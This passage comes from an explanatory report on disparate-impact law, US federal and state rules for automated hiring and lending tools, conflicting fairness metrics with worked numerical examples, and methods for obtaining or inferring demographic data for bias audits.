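On this reading, the employer in the worked example would almost certainly win, since its tool plainly helps to pick out qualified applicants. The employer with the biased ratings would probably win too. The second step is hard to reconcile with the statute. Congress overrode the part of *Wards Cove* that left the burden of persuasion with the claimant, and a presumption that every test is job-related would return much of that burden to claimants.

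The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, followed on 7 August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). In the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, adopted 2–0, the commissioners say that neither ECOA nor the general ban on unfair practices ever authorised such claims. The FTC also agreed to relax obligations it had imposed on two car dealerships, Napleton and Passport, and on one person formerly linked to a third. It will still pursue lenders who discriminate deliberately.

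### The status of the Uniform Guidelines

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978, are the most important text under threat for anyone who wants a measurable standard. Under the Guidelines, using a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, usually by showing with an accepted method that it measures or predicts job performance. The four-fifths rule also comes from the Guidelines.

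The agencies are dropping the Guidelines one at a time. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, removed them from its regulations in July 2026. OPM (2026) cited the Justice Department's opinion and said that federal hiring tests must still be job-related and professionally developed. HR Daily Advisor (2026) reported that the Labor Department published rules on 21 August that remove its own copy, effective 26 October.

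The EEOC's copy matters most, because it applies to private employers generally. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) describes two plans. One would rescind the interpretive parts, including the validation rules, without public comment. The EEOC planned to issue that final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. The other plan, which must go through public comment first, would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. The rescission went to the White House for review in October (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The EEOC had announced no final rule by early December, so the Guidelines were still in effect.

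Losing the applicant records may matter more than losing the validation rules. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual report in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and job category. That proposal attracted more attention, but the report covers people who already have jobs, so it can't be used to calculate a selection rate. The less noticed proposal concerns records on applicants, which are required for calculating an impact ratio.

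In October, the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026).

### What the agencies cannot change

Disparate-impact liability remains part of Title VII until Congress amends the statute or the Supreme Court strikes that liability down. The Justice Department's opinion that it is unconstitutional does not bind courts (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), and private plaintiffs can still bring claims (Arnall Golden Gregory, *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, 2026).

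Rescinding the Guidelines could leave employers worse off. Ogletree Deakins observes that the statute contains both the claim and the defence, and that the Guidelines supplied an agreed way to prove the defence. Employers that followed it had some assurance that their evidence would satisfy a court. Without the Guidelines, they face the same liability but know less about what counts as proof, although judges may well keep using the validation principles they know. The firm advises employers to continue testing and keep their records.

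But private lawsuits are a weak substitute for a regulator. A rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision. A successful claimant can obtain back pay and an order to change the practice, but Title VII allows punitive damages and damages for emotional harm only for intentional discrimination. With damages this limited, few lawyers will pay for a statistical study unless they can sue on behalf of thousands of people at once.

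The Supreme Court might also agree with the administration. The Office of Legal Counsel draws on two voting-rights decisions from 2026 in which the Court took a strict view of government actions that consider race. Neither decision concerned employment, so the constitutional question about Title VII is open.

### Do outcome tests cause discrimination or expose it?

Opponents of disparate impact liability argue mainly that it gives employers an incentive to consider race. If a gap between racial groups can lead to a lawsuit, they say, an employer's safest course is to prevent one, and the surest way to do that is to pay attention to race. Their best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, held a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The department threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and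 the firefighters who had earned promotions did not get them.

The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have been liable. Defenders of the doctrine can therefore cite *Ricci* as proof that the law already punishes this response. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the pressure exists even when an employer would have won in court, and a cautious employer might well prefer a quiet adjustment to a lawsuit.

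The FTC adds that almost every practice affects groups differently, so liability has no natural limit. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who has offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can find a job qualification that mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, but nobody has collected the money. The FTC argues that officials can therefore choose their targets, and that the business necessity defence is too uncertain to reassure anyone. The commissioners also object that where a lender has not recorded race, investigators often infer it from surnames and addresses, which adds further guesswork to the evidence.

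A published numerical tolerance would answer the objection about arbitrary enforcement, because it would limit officials' discretion and let employers know whether they comply. But employers would also have a target to meet, which would strengthen the objection about racial balancing.

Fourteen states made the case for outcome tests in the State Attorneys General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published in September 2026. They argue that neutral rules can exclude people unnecessarily even when less harmful options are available, and that examining effects also uncovers well-disguised deliberate discrimination. They add that the law condemns only unjustified effects, and that the needs of a particular business can justify a gap in outcomes.

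Their argument is especially strong for software. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the campaign group Free Press, notes that most models are not designed to discriminate and simply reflect their inputs and design choices. In the earlier example of label bias, where the tool learned from unfair ratings, the employer and the vendor may both have acted in good faith. If they did, a rule that covers only intent makes neither of them liable and gives neither a legal reason to look for bias. Judges' experience at seeing through pretexts, which the FTC cites in response, does not help when nobody is hiding an intent to discriminate.

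The two sides disagree less about that example than their language suggests, since even the Justice Department would keep liability for irrational or arbitrary practices. They differ on how good an employer's reason has to be. A demanding standard would prohibit the flawed ratings but push some employers to balance by race to avoid lawsuits, while a lenient one would reduce that pressure but allow more flawed ratings. *Ricci* is only one case, and finding out how often employers balance by race for this reason would take broader data.

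The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the employer in the worked example compared two equally accurate models and chose the one with the smaller gap, a rejected applicant from group A could then sue and cite the employer's bias audit as evidence of its purpose. If courts adopted this view, ordinary methods of reducing bias in a model would carry legal risk, and some companies would decide it was safer not to measure bias.

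### What the states require

Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty to look for bias. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Deployers would have had to assess each system's impact and check every year that it was not discriminating. Those that complied would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The act specified no fairness metric and no acceptable level of disparity. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, including that it regulated results regardless of intent.

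The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new act drops the duty of care. Instead, a company that uses automated technology in an important decision must tell the affected person that it is doing so, explain an unfavourable result and offer human review.

These rights help individuals. An applicant whose work history the software misread can have it corrected, and someone who learns that software rejected them can at least consider a discrimination claim. But a rejected applicant from group B would learn only about their own score from the explanation or the human reviewer, not about the gap in selection rates, and the act does not require the company to check for one. Separate Colorado rules still require insurers to test for bias quantitatively.

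California's employment rules, in force since 1 October 2025, cover any "computational process that makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", including résumé screeners and assessment games like those of pymetrics. The rules do not require bias audits, but a court or the state's civil rights agency may consider whether an employer tested its system, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

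A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* (2025) calls this a backdoor way of mandating an audit, but employers can still choose not to test. An employer that tests and finds an impact ratio of 0.76 strengthens its defence if it investigates, but creates evidence against itself if it files the result away. An employer that doubts it would act on such a result may therefore prefer not to test, though it would then have to explain why it hadn't. Employers' lawyers also told Bloomberg Government that their clients do not know what counts as an audit or how to run one without asking applicants about race.

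A second set of California rules, from the state's privacy regulator, also covers housing, education, lending and health care. Companies must assess the risks of their systems, including discrimination, but don't have to test the outputs statistically. From January 2027, they must also notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

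Other states differ most sharply over intent:

- Illinois has since January 2026 barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever they intended. It also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires notice to workers and applicants. It does not require an audit.
- New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. They cover employment, housing and lending, among other areas, and apply to automated tools without prescribing a test for them.
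- Texas prohibits the development or use of AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Its act, also in force since January 2026, provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent.

The hiring tool in the worked example could therefore violate Illinois law in Chicago and comply with the Texas act in Dallas, while Title VII applies in both cities. Only New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of hiring software, and its law covers a narrow range of tools. A national employer will often follow the strictest state's law, because running different software in each state is impractical.

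### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, on the theory that a ban on differential impact could force models to give false results. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on lawsuits, funding conditions and new federal rules.

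In April 2026 the AI company xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's act as a violation of free speech. The Justice Department intervened on its side, arguing that the act denied people equal protection. Within weeks, the legislature replaced the act, removing the duty of care at the centre of both challenges. No court had yet ruled on whether a state may impose such a duty, and the same question applies to laws such as those of Illinois and New Jersey.

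In July 2026, according to Free Press, the FTC proposed a policy that would treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI outputs as deception. If the FTC applied this policy to a lending or hiring model that a company had adjusted to narrow a gap between groups, the company could face federal action for doing what a state encouraged. In its August statement on disparate impact, the FTC expressly left state law in place but warned that complying with it would not necessarily protect a company from FTC action.

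## Which fairness metrics could a regulator choose, and why can they not all be met?

Most of the laws described so far forbid or discourage bias without naming a formula for it, so nobody can test compliance with them directly. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, give the example of a loan system whose applicants must be "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". "Fairly" could refer to approval rates, wrongful refusals or something else. A regulator who wants a measurable standard has to pick a fairness metric, and where base rates differ between groups, meeting one metric rules out meeting others.

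Researchers have defined dozens of metrics. Most compare groups and belong to one of three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. In the formulas below, P(selected | qualified, A) means the share of qualified people in group A whom the tool selects.

### Three families of group metrics

Independence means that the decision does not depend on group membership at all. Its usual metric is demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates:

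P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The hiring tool in the worked example fails this test, with selection rates of 50% and 38% and an impact ratio of 0.76. The metric's weakness is that it doesn't measure whether the selected people can do the job. Chhun and colleagues point out that a bank could achieve demographic parity by approving half of each group at random.

Separation compares people whose true outcome is the same. Equal opportunity, the weaker version, requires equal true positive rates (TPR), meaning that qualified people have the same chance in both groups:

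P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for unqualified people, so that the false positive rates (FPR) are equal too:

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly.

Sufficiency starts from people who received the same decision and compares how many of them were qualified. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values (PPV), the share of selected people who are qualified:

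P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

The tool fails this standard because 80% of selected applicants in group A are qualified (400 of 500), compared with 63% in group B (240 of 380). Full sufficiency also requires the qualified share of rejected applicants to be equal across groups. The tool fails that too, because 20% of rejected applicants in group A are qualified, compared with about 10% in group B.

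Calibration applies the idea of predictive parity to scores. In each group, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 should turn out to be qualified. Without calibration, an employer would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the applicant's group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the employer sets a cut-off, because the selected applicants from one group may cluster just above it while those from the other group score much higher.

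### Metrics that need more than group totals

Conditional demographic disparity subtracts a group's share of the selected applicants from its share of the rejected ones, among applicants who share a legitimate characteristic such as a degree. It then averages the results across these subgroups, weighted by their size. In the example, group B makes up 55% of all rejected applicants and 43% of all selected ones, a disparity of 12 points before any conditioning. If the employer could condition on being qualified, the disparity would be zero, because group B makes up 37.5% of both the selected and the rejected qualified applicants. The metric doesn't require knowing how anyone later performed, but somebody has to decide which characteristics are legitimate.

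Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of Oxford proposed conditional demographic disparity for use in European courts in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). They argue that fairness in EU law depends on context, including who counts as a proper comparator, and that the courts' own rulings have been inconsistent over time. They therefore want companies to report the statistic as a first step and leave the verdict to a judge.

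Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions. A common way to write it limits how far apart two people's scores may be:

|score(i) − score(j)| ≤ L × distance(i, j)

Here L is a constant, and the distance measures how much people i and j differ in ways that matter for the job. Almost all the difficulty is in defining that distance. Chhun and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of similarity always exists, and add that the approach assumes training data free of discrimination. Ramadan and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which two people whose data differ only in a protected attribute must get the same decision. This is easy to test, but a tool that never receives the attribute passes automatically, however heavily it relies on proxies.

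Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. An auditor can't test this just by changing the entry for sex in an applicant's file, because sex may also have affected the applicant's career history. The auditor needs a causal model of which traits would have been different, and people can reasonably disagree about that model. The metric is attractive because it can identify particular applicants. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that looks for individual decisions that would change if the applicant belonged to another group. An operator who wants to find and review harmful decisions could instead select them by group membership alone.

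The results table in the worked example is not enough to calculate either of these last two metrics. They are useful for investigating a tool suspected of bias, but a regulator would struggle to set a general tolerance for them because their values depend on a distance measure or causal model that the company would probably supply.

### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict follows from simple counting. There are two ways to work out the share of a group that is both qualified and selected:

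selection rate × PPV = base rate × TPR

The share of a group that is both selected and truly positive equals the selection rate times the PPV, and also the base rate times the TPR. In group A this is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.50 × 0.80, or 40%. In group B it is 0.38 × 0.63 ≈ 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%. If two groups had the same selection rate, PPV and TPR, they would also have the same base rate. So when base rates differ, at least one of the three must differ, however the tool is built.

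Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar identity for the error rates. Writing p for the base rate, it takes three steps:

1. The share of a group that is selected and qualified is p × TPR. The share that is selected and unqualified is (1 − p) × FPR.
2. Among selected people, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is (1 − PPV)/PPV. It follows that (1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR).
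3. Solving for the false positive rate gives FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, and for group B it is 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8. Both equal 0.2, matching the 20% FPR in each group. Suppose a regulator requires that 80% of selected applicants from group B be qualified, as in group A, and that the TPR stay at 80%. The FPR in group B would then have to be 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 9%, while group A's stays at 20%, so predictive parity and equal error rates cannot both hold.

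The employer can change which metric the tool satisfies by moving the cut-off for group B. The last two columns below, invented like the rest of the example, assume that the tool still distinguishes qualified from unqualified applicants about as well as before.

| | Group A | Group B, as it is | Group B, lower cut-off | Group B, higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of 1,000 | 500 | 380 | 500 | 250 |
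| Qualified people selected (TPR) | 80% | 80% | 92% | 67% |
| Unqualified people selected (FPR) | 20% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Selected people who are qualified (PPV) | 80% | 63% | 55% | 80% |
| Metric satisfied | | Equalised odds | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |

With the lower cut-off, a qualified applicant from group A has a worse chance of being accepted than one from group B, and could fairly complain. With the higher cut-off, the tool rejects a third of group B's qualified applicants and the impact ratio falls to 0.5. American employers are not allowed to set cut-offs by race, so they would need a different test to get either result.

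The same problem arose in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from a Florida county and found that this was true at most cut-offs. But because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, equally reliable labels made some gap in error rates unavoidable.

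*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the corresponding theorem for scores. The theorem concerns three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted property get the same average score in both groups, and people who lack it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

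A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate, p. Let s₁ be the average score of qualified people and s₀ that of unqualified people. Then p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, so s₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − s₁). With a base rate of 50%, s₀ equals 1 − s₁, and with a base rate of 30%, it equals three-sevenths of 1 − s₁. Two groups with these base rates can therefore have the same s₀ and s₁ only if s₀ is 0 and s₁ is 1, meaning that the tool is never wrong. A panel of human recruiters who gave out probabilities would face the same limit.

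*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) mentions one more exception for yes-or-no decisions, which is a tool that never selects an unqualified person. If such a tool selects half of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, its error rates are equal across the groups and its PPV is 100% in both. It still fails full sufficiency, because a third of the people it rejects in group A are qualified, compared with 18% in group B.

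*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) covers all three families and shows that any two of them conflict when base rates differ, unless the tool is useless or perfect. Independence and separation conflict because a group's selection rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.60, which gives the observed gap of 12 points. Removing the gap while keeping error rates equal would require TPR and FPR to be the same, which means the tool would select unqualified people as often as qualified ones.

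Under this formula, a more accurate tool has a larger gap in selection rates, so better technology will not settle the matter. A perfect tool would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.6, which is further below the American four-fifths threshold than the flawed tool's ratio.

Smola and Smola also prove a broader result: whenever the data of two groups differ in any way, a tool can satisfy every metric on a finite checklist and still violate some other metric, even if base rates are equal. This is a good reason not to describe a tool that passes an audit as "certified fair". It is a weaker argument against using metrics, because many of the remaining differences will not matter to anyone. In the COMPAS data, two criteria were enough to bring the remaining difference below what Smola and Smola could measure, but these were the mathematically best two, and a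 regulator would not think of them. They conclude that regulators and designers should choose criteria deliberately for the people affected.

### What approximate equality can rescue

The theorems concern exact equality, which regulators are unlikely to demand. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise shows that the conflict eases gradually as the conditions are relaxed. Neither result does much to show whether a tolerance of, say, 5 percentage points would be enough in practice.

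Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about that question in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They searched five real datasets, on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes, for ways to select people that made the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the PPV all nearly equal across groups. They found such a selection for 29 of 32 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. With a margin of 5 points, these selections generally existed when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20. They were easier to find when base rates were close to 50%. One of the failures was a Ukrainian exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

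The search program was given everyone's true outcome in advance, however. A real model has to predict outcomes, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train one that finds these selections. Their result shows that the theorems do not rule out a workable compromise, but not that companies can reach it. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, partly answer this with a method for adjusting a trained model's decisions to come as close as possible to meeting demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. They report improvements on several metrics with little loss of performance, but the closest achievable result may still fall well short of meeting all three.

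The 20-point difference in base rates makes the worked example a hard case. Suppose a regulator allows gaps of up to 5 points in the TPR, the FPR and the PPV. Even if the tool improved in group B until it selected 85% of qualified and 15% of unqualified applicants, its PPV there would be 71%, still 9 points below group A's. If the FPR also fell to 14% in group A and 9% in group B, the tool could narrowly pass. But the selection rates would be 47% in group A and 32% in group B, and the impact ratio would have dropped from 0.76 to 0.68.

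So greater accuracy makes separation easier to reconcile with sufficiency, the pair that Bell and colleagues studied, but makes both harder to reconcile with independence. Smola and Smola show that the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates times TPR − FPR. To bring that sum down to 5 points in the example, the employer would have to accept a TPR only 25 points above the FPR, compared with 60 points now. Few employers would pay for such a tool. When base rates are fairly close, a tool can satisfy two families at once within a generous tolerance, but a regulator who sets strict tolerances for all three will in many cases ban useful prediction in effect.

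### Which metric fits which harm

Since the metrics conflict, a regulator has to decide which harm matters most in each use.

Equal opportunity is the natural metric when the concern is wrongful refusal, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant or denying a loan to a borrower who would have repaid. It also suits decisions about who receives help. Bell and colleagues describe a school that offers tutoring to students at risk of failing, where the worst error is to pass over a student who needs it.

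To measure wrongful suspicion, a regulator would compare error rates among innocent people. If a benefits agency uses software to flag possible fraud, the regulator would compare the share of honest claimants flagged in each group, known as the false positive rate. Chouldechova shows how a gap in this rate affects sentencing in a simple model where a high-risk label brings the maximum sentence and a low-risk label the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With the 22-point gap ProPublica reported and sentences 12 months apart, these Black defendants would receive sentences 2.6 months longer on average.

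A false positive gives someone an undeserved benefit in the hiring example but an undeserved penalty in the COMPAS case. A standard that referred only to "false positive rates" could therefore lead auditors to measure the wrong error. Regulators could avoid this by describing the harmful error in ordinary words, such as "honest claimants flagged for investigation".

Demographic parity suits cases where the concern is unequal access, especially where no reliable measure of merit exists or where the whole purpose is to reach people, as with the job advertisements that Facebook showed mostly to one sex. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Predictive parity is relevant when a mistaken approval causes harm. A loan may leave someone who can't repay it over-indebted, so a group whose approvals are less reliable suffers more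 of this harm.

Protecting people against one harm can worsen another. Chhun and colleagues give an invented example in which 80 of 100 people in one group would repay a loan and 50 of 100 in the other. A model fully satisfies sufficiency because, in both groups, 95% of approved borrowers repay and 80% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. Yet it rejects 4 of the 80 people who would repay in the first group (5%) and 12 of the 50 in the second (24%).

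For banks and insurers, the same French discussion paper, published in July 2026 and not an official position of the supervisor, suggests choosing a metric by answering three questions:

1. Does a rule require demographic parity? The authors find no such requirement for finance in French or EU law. The case that comes closest is *Test-Achats* (2011), in which the EU's Court of Justice ended different insurance premiums for men and women. They read the judgment as forbidding insurers to use sex as an input, not as requiring equal average premiums.
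2. Do the groups differ significantly? If they have similar levels of risk, demographic parity is a reasonable choice. If not, the authors prefer separation or sufficiency. Large differences in base rates speak for separation, because sufficiency could shut out much of the disadvantaged group. Large differences in the explanatory variables, such as income, often speak for sufficiency.
3. Which kind of reliability matters more? A lender that mainly wants to avoid bad loans should look at sufficiency. One that mainly wants to avoid turning away creditworthy people should look at separation.

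The first question is useful because it stops companies from assuming a legal duty that doesn't exist, though a gap in approvals can still lead a court to ask for a justification. The second is harder to apply than it looks because groups with different repayment rates usually have different incomes too, so the advice often supports conflicting choices. The paper acknowledges this and makes the answer depend on whether the differences reflect risk that the lender legitimately wants to consider or historical bias that it should not reproduce. That is a political and moral judgment, and the paper recommends that senior management take part in it instead of leaving it to data scientists. A regulator might reasonably doubt whether it should be left to the company at all.

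### What each metric assumes about existing inequality

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan, 2023) compares fairness metrics with the reasoning of the Court of Justice and finds that both rest on moral assumptions that often go unstated. Chhun and colleagues try to state these assumptions for three metrics. In their account, choosing demographic parity means treating current inequalities as a product of history, choosing sufficiency means treating them as real differences between the groups, and separation lies between the two.

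Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make a similar division in *Bias preservation in machine learning* (2020). They call metrics such as equalised odds and predictive parity "bias preserving" because these treat recorded outcomes as correct and only check that the tool reproduces them equally well for each group. Demographic parity and its conditional version do not assume that recorded outcomes are correct. Wachter and her colleagues read EU law as aiming at real equality of opportunity, not only formally equal treatment, and so argue that a company should have to justify choosing a bias-preserving metric.

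But people can favour those metrics without accepting the inequality behind the data. Someone may think a gap in repayment comes entirely from past discrimination and still want lenders to use accurate scores, because default harms the borrower too. They might prefer to fix the cause through schools, wages or taxes. Those who reject liability for unequal outcomes have a further reason to prefer calibrated scores with one cut-off for everyone, since this treats people with the same estimated risk alike and gives nobody an advantage because of their group.

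Both positions assume that the recorded outcomes are roughly right, but critics reply that they often are not. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that arrest records reflect police surveillance as well as crime, and that performance ratings reflect how employees are supervised as well as how they work. A measured difference in base rates may therefore come partly from how institutions treated the groups.

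In one case researchers know that this happened. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used data from an experiment that had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 American job openings. The résumés were comparable except for age, but employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones, so the difference in base rates came from the employers. The researchers resampled the data to equalise the callback rates, a common remedy, and then trained hiring models on it. The models seemed fair when judged against the employers' decisions. The researchers then corrected the decisions that age had most likely determined, until both groups had equal callback rates. Judged against the corrected decisions, the models showed a disparity of about 10 percentage points.

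Training on the corrected data reduced the measured disparity by up to 60% compared with the usual remedy. But the correction requires knowing that the two groups were equally qualified, and the experimenters knew this only because they had written the résumés. In an ordinary applicant pool, an unequal base rate could reflect biased records, a real difference or both. When Sariola and colleagues made their data more like an ordinary pool, the standard metrics sometimes identified the wrong group as disadvantaged.

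In the earlier example of label bias, managers underrated 100 capable people in group B. Correcting the records changes the group's TPR from 80% to 65% and its PPV from 63% to 68%, but its selection rate stays at 38% because that calculation does not use the managers' ratings. Demographic parity is therefore the only group metric here that a company cannot improve by keeping biased records, so the selection rate is worth reporting even if a regulator sets its tolerance on another metric. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) recommends reporting several metrics because a single one can hide the trade-off that people most need to see.

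## How can a gap between groups be established with missing data and small samples?

To calculate any of the group metrics, an auditor must know each person's group, which most firms don't record. The French banks and insurers that Chhun and colleagues consulted mostly collect only sex, age and place of residence, plus health data for some insurance policies. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages, where a separate law requires it (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). An auditor can try to collect the missing information, infer it from names and addresses, or test the software on invented applicants instead. Even with complete records, there may be too few people to distinguish a real gap from chance.

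### Collecting sensitive data lawfully

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies. Sex and age are ordinary personal data. A European company can therefore compare men with women fairly easily, but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

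The AI Act provides one. Its new Article 4a, inserted by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Unlike the postponed high-risk duties, the permission already applies, so that providers can prepare. It has six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
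- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and could not use anything else.

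The same conditions apply to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Legislators extended the permission because deployers can also cause bias, and because tools outside the high-risk list, such as those that score applications for public permits, can exclude people. When the extension was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

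The final text leaves some doubt about tests on a system already in use. For providers of high-risk systems, it refers to the duty to examine training, validation and testing data. The wording for deployers is broader and mentions outputs that influence later inputs. An employer therefore seems free to check whom its hiring tool rejected, but it is less clear whether the tool's vendor may do the same. The ban on sharing also complicates independent audits, because an employer relying on Article 4a could not simply send the file to an outside auditor.

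Even when employers are allowed to process data, applicants may not supply it. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because people who want a job may not feel free to refuse.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

American auditors often estimate race instead. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on who has a surname with figures on who lives in an area:

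P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / sum of the same product over all races

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. One of them lives in a neighbourhood with 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. The probability that this person is Black is 0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005), or 80%. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names. Both methods assume that, among people of the same race, names and addresses are unrelated, although relatives with the same surname often live near each other.

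Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their own race. The method labelled 81% of them correctly, but it labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters (about a third) as white, and more than a fifth of the people it labelled Black were white.

Errors like these mix the groups. Suppose groups A and B in the worked example were white and Black applicants, and the auditor mislabelled them at the North Carolina rates. If the errors were unrelated to who was selected, the measured selection rates would be about 49% and 41% instead of 50% and 38%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.84, and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule only because of the mislabelling.

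In practice, the errors are often related to the outcome, which can make the gap look larger instead. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Blending alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap by inferred race was $3.42. This is probably because the method is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher. The inferred gap was still 31% too large after adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment.

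*STRATA* (2025), a paper proposing a rival to BISG, reviews evidence that BISG mislabelled 15% of Florida voters and often classified members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. In small-business lending, such errors distorted measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

Some people are especially hard to classify:

- About 10% of Americans have surnames that the census table omits, so BISG gives them the national average as a starting point, as *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) explains. Many of the omitted surnames belong to minorities, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).
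- Women who take the surname of a husband of another race may get his race instead of their own. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias depends on how common such surnames are, how much they mislead the method, and how far these women's outcomes differ from those of other women of their race.

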